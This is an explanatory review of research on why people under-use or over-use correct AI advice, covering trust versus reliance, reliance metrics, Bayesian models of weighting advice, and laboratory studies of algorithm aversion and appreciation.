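# Why people struggle to use correct AI advice: trust, explanation and interface design

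## What it means to use a correct AI answer well

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on medical diagnoses, loans, hiring, bail and many smaller matters. Usually the AI recommends and a person decides, partly for the sake of accountability. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond AI advice* that the law can hold a human expert responsible for a decision in a way that it cannot hold an algorithm, and the European Union's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. Another reason is the hope that decisions will be more accurate. People and AI systems make different mistakes, so a person who sees the AI's answer ought to be able to accept its corrections and reject its errors.

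People who use an accurate AI often make worse decisions than the AI would make alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, cites a task in which people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. The help improved their accuracy, but they would have done better still by copying the AI every time. This result is augmentation as *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it, because people decided better with the AI than without it. It is not complementarity, which requires person and AI together to beat either one alone.

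The easy diagnosis is that people distrust machines. Some do, but people who trust an AI lose its correct answers too.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's belief about how far they can depend on an AI system, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and researchers measure it from their decisions. In *Trust in Automation*, an influential review, Lee and See (2004) argued that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, yet have no time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on advice from someone they distrust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option.

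Studies that measure both trust in an AI and use of its advice find only a loose link between them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a questionnaire about relying on the AI followed its advice more often, but the scores accounted for only 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. Schemmer and colleagues had about 200 people sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake with an AI's help, and gave half of them explanations of the advice. The two groups rated their trust in the AI almost identically, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. Yet the group with explanations accepted the AI's corrections 39% of the time, against 30% in the other group, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. So a survey in which doctors say they trust a tool is weak evidence of what they do when it contradicts them.

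People can rely on automation too much or too little. Writing in 1997 about automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called these "misuse" and "disuse", and traced much disuse to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation failed, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits. Excessive reliance may get more attention partly because it can cause accidents that are officially investigated, as the grounding was, while lost benefits are not.

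Research on AI advice applies the same distinction to single decisions. Under-reliance means keeping one's own wrong answer when the AI's advice is correct. Over-reliance means giving up a correct answer, or failing to form one, because of wrong AI advice.

### Where a correct answer gets lost

A person has to take several steps to turn a correct AI answer into a correct decision. After they describe the case and the AI answers, they have to notice the part of the answer that is right, believe it, weigh it against their own view, and act.

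Each step can fail independently. A patient who leaves out a symptom may get a sensible answer to the wrong question, as happened to some members of the public in an Oxford experiment with medical chatbots. Noticing the right part is hard when the adviser is a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-trained system behind a chatbot. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* that an LLM's output can be partly correct, so the user has to sort it rather than accept or reject all of it.

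People can still answer incorrectly when an AI gives them a short list that includes the right answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw an AI model's two leading candidate answers. On questions the model had answered correctly, one of the two was the right answer, and people gave it 60.9% of the time, compared with 43.5% without help and the 50% expected from picking between the two at random.

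Someone who notices a correct AI answer may still mistake it for an error. They may also find it plausible but consider their own view more plausible, which laboratory studies measure as a low weight on advice. A doctor who has privately come to agree with the AI's diagnosis may still not act on it, because the doctor will be held responsible for the result.

If each of the six steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, a correct answer would reach the final decision only 53% of the time. The steps also need different remedies. Greater trust may help a person believe the answer, but it doesn't help a patient who left out a symptom. Most laboratory experiments skip the first step because the researchers give the AI the case themselves, so these experiments cannot detect losses at that step.

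### Two measures and a worked example

For the later steps, Schemmer and colleagues devised a pair of measures that many experiments now use. A person answers a question, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. The researchers set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, explain, nobody can tell in such a case whether the person relied on the AI or merely held the same opinion. The disagreements yield two proportions:

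- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Perfect use of advice would put both at 100%.

In an invented set of 100 yes-or-no cases, a person working alone is right in 70. The AI is right in 25 of the 30 cases the person gets wrong, and wrong in 5 of the 70 the person gets right, so it scores 90 alone. With the AI's advice, the person switches to its correct answer in 10 of those 25 cases (a RAIR of 40%) and keeps their own correct answer in 4 of those 5 (an RSR of 80%). The person changes nothing when the two agree.

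| Person's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Right at the end | Right with perfect use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 10 | 25 |
| Right | Wrong | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 79 | 95 |

The person gains 9 cases over working alone, finishes 11 behind the AI, and falls 16 short of perfect use. Under-reliance accounts for 15 of those 16 and over-reliance for one. The general rule for this set is:

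correct decisions = 65 + (25 × RAIR) + (5 × RSR)

Raising RAIR by ten percentage points would let the person get 2.5 more cases right, and raising RSR by ten points would add half a case. If RSR stayed at 80%, the person would need a RAIR above 84% to beat the AI.

How much these habits reduce accuracy depends on the AI. Suppose it corrected the person in only 5 cases and misled them in 25, which would make it right half the time. If the person still accepted 40% of the corrections and rejected 80% of the misleading advice, they would get 67 cases right, fewer than if they worked alone. Reluctance to change one's mind therefore loses many correct answers when the AI is good, but is a sound defence when it is poor.

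The invented proportions are close to measured ones. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, by people ranging from dermatologists to online volunteers. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. Correct disagreements made up 21% of all cases and incorrect ones 13%, so under-reliance led to a wrong answer in roughly 14 of every hundred decisions and over-reliance in fewer than 3. Schemmer and colleagues found a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72% among participants who saw no explanations, but they had picked the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, which made caution reasonable.

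Both measures are limited because they need a first answer from the person. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, note that in many real settings nobody records an independent judgment before the AI's recommendation appears. Asking for one may also anchor people to it, which would make them look more stubborn in experiments than they otherwise would be.

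The two proportions also have to be read together, because a design change can raise one and lower the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations based on examples raised RAIR compared with explanations that highlighted features of the case, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation.

### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

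A simpler statistic is the share of cases in which the final decision matches the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found it in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. In the invented example, the share is 81%, but in 70 of those 81 matches the person had already chosen the same answer before seeing the advice. The person followed the advice in 11 of the 30 cases where it could have made a difference, yet 81% looks like healthy use of a system that is right 90% of the time.

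Agreement with an AI is also a poor guide to accuracy, because people who agree with it equally often can differ widely in how many decisions they get right. Schoeffer and colleagues consider an AI that is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person who accepts 7 of its 10 recommendations. Every decision is right if the person accepts the 7 correct recommendations and rejects the 3 wrong ones, but only 4 are right if all 3 rejections fall on correct recommendations. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad and accepts 70% of it at random can expect to be right 58% of the time.

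A person does need to agree with an accurate AI most of the time to match its accuracy. If the AI is right 90% of the time, someone who overrides more than one in five of its answers cannot do as well, however good their judgment, because more than half of those overrides would replace correct answers with wrong ones.

Final accuracy is a better measure, but it can rise just because people follow the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases that people handled appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ measurably between correct and incorrect advice. When the AI is usually right, following it more often improves accuracy even if people have no skill at spotting its errors.

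### What calibrated trust leaves out

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an AI and how often it is right. Designers often pursue it by publishing a system's accuracy. But a person whose trust matches the AI's accuracy on average can still misjudge which individual answers to trust.

Suppose the person in the example learns that the AI is right 90% of the time and knows that their own figure is 70%. With no other information, the best policy is to always follow the AI, which gives 90 correct decisions but loses the 5 cases where the person knew better. Now suppose they also learn that the AI is right in 25 of every 30 disagreements, so they follow it in 25 of them, chosen at random. On average, they will accept about 21 of the AI's 25 corrections and keep about one of their own 5 correct answers. The expected total is just under 87 correct decisions, fewer than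 if they had always followed the AI, even though they rely on it exactly as often as it is right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) turn this into a general method in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then calculate the best score possible at that level of reliance, which requires following the AI in the cases where doing so helps most. The reliance loss is the gap between this score and the score from perfect use, and it comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The discrimination loss is the gap between this score and the person's actual score, and it comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

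The person who finished at 79 had accepted 11 recommendations. If all 11 had corrected mistakes, the total would have been 81, so 14 of the 16 missing cases are reliance loss and 2 are discrimination loss. For the person who followed the AI in 25 randomly chosen disagreements, the entire loss is discrimination loss.

People can rely on an AI too much or too little overall, or they can rely on it for the wrong questions, and which problem matters more varies with the task. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people answered questions from the American law school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People relied on the AI somewhat too much, but correcting this would have helped very little, because nearly all of the loss came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Berger and colleagues describe a task using hotel reviews in which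 people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. These people could have improved a good deal just by taking more of the advice, even if they got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

How much a person could gain by getting better at spotting the AI's mistakes depends on the kind of mistakes it makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person could learn to recognise, from random errors, which have none. If all the AI's errors in the invented example were random, the person would do best by copying every answer, which would give 90 rather than the 95 of perfect use.

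## How an ideal user would combine AI advice with their own judgment

To judge whether someone uses advice too little or too much, researchers need a standard for the right amount. They usually derive that standard from probability theory, by working out what a person who reasoned without error would conclude from both their own evidence and the AI's output.

### Updating in odds

Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives. The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A doctor who puts the probability of a disease at 20% gives it odds of 1 to 4. The doctor then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio of the evidence, which is the rate at which the evidence appears in patients with the disease divided by the rate in patients without it.

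Suppose an AI flags 90% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, a flag multiplies the odds of disease by nine. A doctor who put the probability of disease at 20% before seeing the flag should raise it to 69%, while one who started at 5% should raise it to only 32%. If their rule is to treat whenever disease is more likely than not, the first doctor should now treat, and the second would be right to override the flag.

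Many AI systems report a probability instead of a flag, and that probability already takes into account how common the disease is. If one patient in ten has the disease, the odds before any evidence are 1 to 9. If the AI then reports 50%, the odds have risen to 1 to 1, which means the evidence favours disease by a factor of 9. A doctor who takes "50%" to mean "no information" ignores this evidence.

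### A model of imperfect updating

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. In natural logarithms, the doctor's own odds count as −1.39 and the AI's flag as +2.20, and the total of +0.81 corresponds to 69%. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, adapt a model that the economist David Grether published in 1980, in which people may give either term the wrong weight:

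final log-odds = b × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio) + d × (own log-odds)

An ideal user gives full weight to both the AI's information (b = 1) and their own (d = 1), and adjusts for any evidence the two share. In automation neglect, b is smaller than d, so the person gives the AI's information too little weight relative to their own. In automation bias, b is larger than d, so they give it too much. If b and d are equal but below 1, the person favours neither source but ends up less certain than the evidence warrants.

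Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88 from an experiment with professional radiologists. The table applies those weights to the doctor who starts at 20% and sees the flag. It also includes an invented user with automation bias.

| User | b | d | AI's evidence as counted | Own view as counted | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 1 | +2.20 | −1.39 | 69% |
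| Automation neglect (radiologists' estimates) | 0.26 | 0.88 | +0.57 | −1.22 | 34% |
| Automation bias (invented) | 2 | 1 | +4.39 | −1.39 | 95% |

The doctor with the radiologists' weights moves from 20% to 34% in response to the AI, but still does not treat. They count evidence of 9 to 1 as if it were about 1.8 to 1. The AI's evidence would have to be about 109 to 1 to bring them to 50%, when 4 to 1 should be enough.

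### Why too little weight does no harm and too much can

Agarwal and colleagues prove that if d = 1 and the person allows correctly for shared evidence, giving the AI too little weight never makes its advice harmful. Advice is harmful here if it leads to a decision that is worse, given all the evidence available, than the one the person would have made without the AI. Even an ideal user will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong.

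Someone who underweights advice still moves in the right direction and never too far. The doctor at 20% needs evidence of at least 4 to 1 to reach 50%, but with b at one half, the doctor would need 16 to 1. Any flag that changes this doctor's decision is therefore more than strong enough to justify the change. Flags between 4 to 1 and 16 to 1 should change the decision but don't, so in those cases the doctor does what they would have done without the flag.

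When b is 2, evidence of 2 to 1 is enough to change the decision. If the AI supplies evidence of 3 to 1, the correct probability is 43% and the doctor should leave the patient untreated, but this doctor estimates 69% and treats. They would have decided correctly without the AI. This mistake occurs with moderately strong evidence, because very strong evidence would justify treatment at any reasonable weight.

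Misjudging one's own evidence can also do harm. Suppose missing the disease is four times as bad as a false alarm, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 20%. The doctor's own estimate is 19%, and the AI's output is neutral. If the AI's presence lowers d, the weight the doctor gives their own evidence, to 0.88, the doctor's estimate rises to 22% and they treat the patient despite having learned nothing new.

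These results qualify the familiar principle that extra information cannot hurt because one can always ignore it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* divides the effect of advice into the value of what the AI adds to the person's knowledge and a penalty for using it badly. The penalty is zero for an ideal user, but anyone else can end up worse off with the AI than without it if the penalty exceeds the value of the new information.

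### Shared evidence and double counting

So far we have assumed that the AI's evidence is independent of the doctor's, but both often rely partly on the same scan or test result. Treating their views as independent evidence in such cases is called signal dependence neglect.

Suppose that 25% of patients like this one have the disease, and that a faint shadow on the X-ray is twice as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. A doctor who sees the shadow should raise the probability of disease from 25% to 40%. The AI's output also favours disease by 2 to 1, but it is based only on the same shadow, so the doctor should stay at 40%. A doctor who counts it as fresh evidence goes to 57% and treats. The advice made this decision worse even though the AI read the X-ray correctly and the doctor gave its output no more weight than it would deserve on its own.

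Ignoring the evidence they share with the AI can even push people in the wrong direction. Suppose the shadow is dense and six times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it, so that the doctor alone reaches 67%. The AI's output combines the shadow with a second sign, which the doctor has missed and which counts against disease by 3 to 1, so the output favours disease by only 2 to 1. An ideal user would realise that such a shadow should have produced a more confident output, infer that something else counted against disease, and drop to 40%. A doctor who multiplies their own odds by the AI's would instead rise to 80%, because they would count the shadow twice.

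| What the AI's output rests on | Doctor alone | Ideal user | Double counting, full weight | Double counting, quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same faint shadow | 40% | 40% | 57% | 44% |
| The dense shadow and a contrary sign | 67% | 40% | 80% | 70% |

The last column shows that giving the AI little weight limits the damage from double counting but does not correct the direction. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, for any positive b and d, advice can harm someone who neglects shared evidence.

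In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much a person should reduce the weights on their own view and the AI's when the two share evidence. They treat each side's knowledge as a collection of clues and define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who knows only what each side's clues add up to cannot subtract the shared clues exactly, so they have to reduce the weights instead. If the person and the AI are equally capable, each view should get a weight of 1/(1 + overlap). The weight is 1 when there is no overlap, 2/3 when half the clues are shared, and 1/2, a plain average, when all are. If the AI has every clue the person has and more, the ideal weight on the person's own view is zero.

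In this model, a weak AI makes people who ignore the overlap between its clues and their own less accurate once they already hold more than half of its clues. If they give the AI only half the weight they should, this happens only once they hold more than three quarters. Distrust can therefore protect people who double count, but it also stops them benefiting from a strong AI, so the best level of trust depends on the system. The model's losses from double counting are small. By its formula, with 90% overlap and correct trust, a person who is right 76% of the time alone would fall to about 75% at worst.

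How much evidence people and AI systems share varies by task. Kong and colleagues estimated the overlap for online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with help from two older language models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 20% in mathematics, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Double counting this shared evidence could do little harm to the workers' answers. The same analysis found that they gave the AI only 0.285 of its ideal weight, which could do a good deal more harm. Radiologists are more exposed to double counting because they and the AI read the same image.

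### Why people give advice too little weight

A low value of b describes behaviour but doesn't explain it. Psychologists studied the same pattern in advice between people long before AI advisers were common, and they call it egocentric discounting. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attribute it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinion but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If the same is true of AI, its visible errors would damage trust more than correct advice would build it.

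Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012), in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, tested how people use others' estimates when they have no basis for their own. They asked 67 students to estimate the calories in various foods. The first group knew the food, made an estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The second group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter. The second group's average error was 66 calories, compared with 76 for the first group, but they were less confident. The first group kept their initial estimate in just over half the cases. Averaging the six numbers would have cut the error to about 55.

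In a second experiment, the researchers did not ask for a first estimate, and the errors were almost the same. People evidently form a view and stick to it even when nobody asks them to state it. Asking for a first answer does not seem to cause this stubbornness, which is somewhat reassuring for experiments that use first answers to measure reliance.

Averaging worked well here because the advisers were about as accurate as the students. The thesis chapter *Context of advice* points out that a more accurate adviser should get more than equal weight. Many AI systems are more accurate than the people they advise.

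Missing reasons do not fully explain why people discount advice. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with pairs of people, in which participants responded less to information their partner had discovered than to equally relevant information they had discovered themselves. This remained true when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly, and even when participants saw it appear themselves. Some of the discount seems to depend on who discovered the information, so people might still discount advice from an AI that explains itself fully.

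Another explanation is that people misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose a person feels 90% sure of their answer to a yes-or-no question, but is right only 70% of the time when they feel that sure. An AI that is right 80% of the time disagrees, and its errors are independent of theirs. The person's answer has a 37% chance of being correct, so they should switch. But even if they judge the AI's accuracy correctly, their overconfidence leads them to put the chance at 69% and keep their answer. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin in which radiologists with more accurate beliefs about their own performance gained more from AI assistance.

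People may also misjudge the AI. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their radiologists broke the rules of probability or applied them to a mistaken idea of how the AI works. Someone who believes that a flag worth 9 to 1 is worth only 1.8 to 1 will behave like someone who knows its value and discounts it. Accurate information about the AI's performance should help the first person but would do little for the second.

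A third possibility is that people would accept the correction if they could easily confirm it. Suppose a wrong decision costs $100 and a person thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI is right and they are wrong. A conclusive check would be worth up to $30 to them. If the time and effort of checking are worth more than that, they will keep their own answer. If they underestimated the AI's chance as 5%, a check would seem worth at most $5, so they would seldom discover their mistake. Experiments can test this explanation directly by varying how much time and effort checking takes.

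All of these explanations may apply to the same person, but distinguishing them matters because each has a different remedy: reasons for the advice, feedback on the person's own record, information about the AI's record, or quicker ways to verify an answer.

### When discounting is reasonable

Some users who appear to neglect an AI's advice are using it well, most clearly when they know something the AI does not. The AI in the radiology experiment used only the X-ray, while a radiologist normally also has the patient's history. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of an opaque patch that could be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is the most likely cause, but if the patient has no persistent cough, cancer becomes more probable.

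Psychologists call cases where a person knows something decisive that a formula leaves out "broken leg" cases. The name comes from Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema and an observer who knows he has just broken his leg. The risk is that people see such exceptions too often. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a simple test for when overriding the AI improves accuracy. They assume that the AI is more accurate than the person and that the person changes nothing when the two agree. The person and AI together are then more accurate than either alone if, and only if, the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it.

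The person in the earlier invented example, who finished with 79 correct decisions out of 100, fails this test badly, because they were right in only 4 of the 19 cases where they overrode the AI. Real experts can come much closer and still fail. Campagner and colleagues analysed data from 12 radiologists reading knee scans with a simulated AI. When the radiologists disagreed with the AI and kept their own answer, they were right in 202 of 440 cases (46%). Their final accuracy was 77%, below the AI's 80%.

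The content of an answer can also justify setting it aside. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that settled each disagreement between worker and AI using only the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With the weaker Llama model, it did 1.4 percentage points worse than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers' ability to read the AI's answer and judge its reasoning, which the rule could not do.

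Users also have good reason to depart from a recommendation that assumes different stakes from their own. If missing a disease is twice as bad as a false alarm, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease exceeds one third. An AI that puts the probability at 40% and labels the case "no disease" has applied a threshold of 50%. A doctor who accepts the 40% and treats has used the information correctly, but a study that compares their decision with the label will record a rejection. With the same stakes, even the doctor in the first example who reached only 34% would treat, because 34% is just above the threshold, so the patient would not be harmed by automation neglect.

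Finally, a person may reasonably doubt that the AI works as advertised. Suppose there is an even chance that the system with the 9-to-1 flag has failed in this hospital and now flags half of all patients at random. On average, a flag would then appear in 70% of patients with the disease and 30% of those without, so it would multiply the odds of disease by only about 2.3. An ideal user who put the chance of disease at 20% before seeing the flag would raise it to 37%, close to the 34% produced by the radiologists' weights. The thesis chapter *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* makes a similar, broader argument about human advisers. People who discount advice in a laboratory lose money, but they learned their habits in a world where trusting too readily can have very bad consequences.

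This defence has limits, because a doubt of that size should shrink as the user sees the system perform. In many experiments, the researchers also tell people how accurate the AI is. Giving the advice little weight is harder to justify when the AI has a long and visible record of success.

### A benchmark for the cost of each error

Guo and colleagues build their method on the same idea of an ideal user, and ask what that user could achieve with the information available at the time of the decision. The earlier example relied on hindsight, because it compared the person with someone who always knew whether the person or the AI was right, which nobody knows when they decide. It attributed 14 of the 16 missing cases to following the AI too rarely (reliance loss) and 2 to following it in the wrong place (discrimination loss). The person accepted only one wrong answer, but that accounts for both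 of the last two cases, because they gave up a correct answer of their own and could have used that acceptance to correct a mistake.

In the invented set of 100 cases, person and AI disagree in 30. Suppose the person's confidence gives some clue to who is right:

| Person's confidence | Disagreements | AI right | Person right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 24 | 23 | 1 |
| Sure | 6 | 2 | 4 |

An ideal user follows the AI when unsure and their own view when sure. This gives 92 correct decisions, including the 65 cases in which the user and the AI were both right from the start. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. Their rational baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, here the AI with 90. Combining the two judgments case by case can therefore add at most 2 correct decisions.

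The actual person followed the AI in only 11 disagreements and scored 79, 13 below the benchmark. Had they chosen those 11 from the cases where they felt unsure, they would have averaged about 80.1. So roughly 11.9 of the 13 lost cases come from following the AI too rarely, and 1.1 from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the possible gain of 2 to compare experiments with different tasks.

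This approach also changes what counts as a mistake. If the AI has a 51% chance of being right in a disagreement, a person who keeps their own answer loses almost nothing on average. Researchers who count how often people reject correct advice give that choice the same weight as rejecting an answer that was 95% likely to be right.

Researchers can also use the benchmark to identify experiments that had little chance of finding complementarity. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained very little by also considering the participants' judgments. Participants who saw the AI's accuracy and those who saw a heatmap of the words behind its prediction had similar reliance losses, but those who saw the accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss.

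Researchers do not know the true chance that the AI is right in each case, so they can only estimate the benchmark. Guo and colleagues estimate an upper limit by treating the collected data as the complete truth, which comes close to hindsight when every case is unique. For a lower limit, they group similar cases together. Their conclusions held with both limits. The method also assumes that people must choose between two answers, so it does not fit estimates such as a price or a dose, where they can settle on a value in between. Researchers also cannot tell from a large discrimination loss whether people misjudged the AI or themselves. Guo and colleagues suggest conveying the AI's accuracy better if people misjudged the AI, and telling people how well they perform on the task if they misjudged themselves.

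## Laboratory studies of how much weight people give AI advice

Most laboratory studies of advice use a design that psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A person makes an estimate, sees some advice, and then makes a final estimate. Researchers use the three numbers to calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, sees advice of 60 and revises their estimate to 46 has moved 6 of the 20 units towards the advice, which is a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

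The best weight to give advice depends on how accurate the person and the adviser are. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, it is 0.5, a plain average. If their errors are still independent but the person's typical error is 20 and the adviser's is 10, the best weight rises to 0.8, which brings the typical error down to about 9. A weight of 0.3 gives a typical error of about 14, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the adviser.

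People usually move their estimates about a third of the way toward the advice they receive. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way when the description of the adviser suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Even when the description suggested high quality, they gave the advice slightly less weight than their own estimates.

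An average of 0.3 on this measure could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way toward the advice, or that three people in ten adopted it fully and the rest ignored it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore separately counts how often people changed their answer at all. On three of its four tasks, they did so about six percentage points more often after AI advice than after human advice. On the fourth, detecting sarcasm, they changed 34% of answers after AI advice and 40% after human advice.

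The ratio is also hard to interpret when the first estimate is close to the advice. A person who goes from 58 to 63 after seeing advice of 60 gets a weight of 2.5. Researchers often limit weights to the range from 0 to 1, which also hides anyone who moved away from the advice. If the first estimate equals the advice, the weight is undefined, although the agreement may have made the person much more confident. Like the rate of agreement with an AI, the weight alone does not show whether following the advice was a good idea.

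### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

The best-known evidence that people reject good algorithms comes from a different design, in which people choose between relying on their own forecasts and an algorithm's. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments of this kind. In one, 361 people used application data to predict how well business students had done relative to their classmates. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students.

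In all four experiments that varied whether people saw the model's forecasts, those who had seen them were less likely to choose the model. Yet human errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in the student task, and 90–97% larger in a task of ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 participants who saw both the model's and human practice forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better chose it less often than people who had not seen it forecast, although in one of the four experiments that difference could have been due to chance.

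Seeing the model make errors lowered people's confidence in it, from 3.04 to 2.49 on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Seeing a human make larger errors usually didn't lower their confidence in the human. In an airline experiment with 1,036 people, those who saw both their own forecasts and the model's estimated their own average error almost exactly right, at 8.3 ranks. They overestimated the model's average error, at 6.5 ranks when it was 4.4.

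Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people expected too much of the model at first. Participants in the same experiment who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it ranked only 6 perfectly. The human forecasters ranked only about 2 perfectly, so even disappointed participants had no reason to switch to them. Dietvorst and colleagues called the pattern algorithm aversion, and later found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

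### Weighting an algorithm above other people

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used the estimate-and-revise design and got an apparently opposite result. They showed everyone the same number and changed only its label. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then saw advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. This advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed their guesses.

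| Task | People | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Position of songs in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction between strangers | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The photograph again, with university participants | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Visual estimate, with both sources explained | 671 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

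The researchers named this preference algorithm appreciation. When they asked 119 academics to predict the result of the romance experiment, the academics on average wrongly expected people to give more weight to the human advice.

People can show this kind of appreciation for an algorithm and still severely under-use its advice. In the last experiment in the table, participants knew that the human advice came from one randomly chosen person and that the algorithm drew on the estimates of 314 people. The ideal weights were therefore about 0.5 for the person and almost 1 for the algorithm. Participants gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but they fell short of the ideal by 0.66 for the algorithm and only 0.26 for the person.

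### Why both results can hold

The two sets of experiments differ in whether people saw the algorithm's mistakes. Participants in the labelling experiments never learned how accurate the algorithm was. Those in the betting experiments who had not seen the model make forecasts also began with more confidence in it than in themselves. Logg and colleagues point out that researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although it is about how people react after seeing an algorithm make mistakes.

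People's willingness to use an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task and asked 403 people to choose between an algorithm's estimate and a person's before they had seen any forecasts. 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, while 66% chose it over their own. Both groups were equally confident in the algorithm, but people rated themselves above the other participant. Much of what looks like distrust of algorithms may therefore be people's confidence in their own judgment.

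Dietvorst and colleagues found further evidence for this when they varied the payment rule. Some participants earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, an easy target. Compared with people given harder targets, they were more confident in their own forecasts and less likely to choose the model, although they rated the model about the same.

Expertise also seems to reduce the weight people give to advice. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 national security professionals, who forecast events more often in their jobs. The workers gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, but the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice was labelled as coming from an algorithm, the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the workers'. The professionals were one small group, and 67 of the 70 were men, so they may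 have differed from the online workers in ways unrelated to expertise.

The type of task also matters. MIT Sloan describes a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies, with over 80,000 participants, in which people preferred AI if it seemed more capable than a human and the task did not call for a personal approach. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) notes that people often prefer algorithms for objective, quantitative tasks and humans for subjective ones. The romance experiment does not fit this pattern, possibly because its participants revised an estimate after seeing advice from a single source, whereas researchers often measure preferences by type of task by asking people to choose between sources or rate them.

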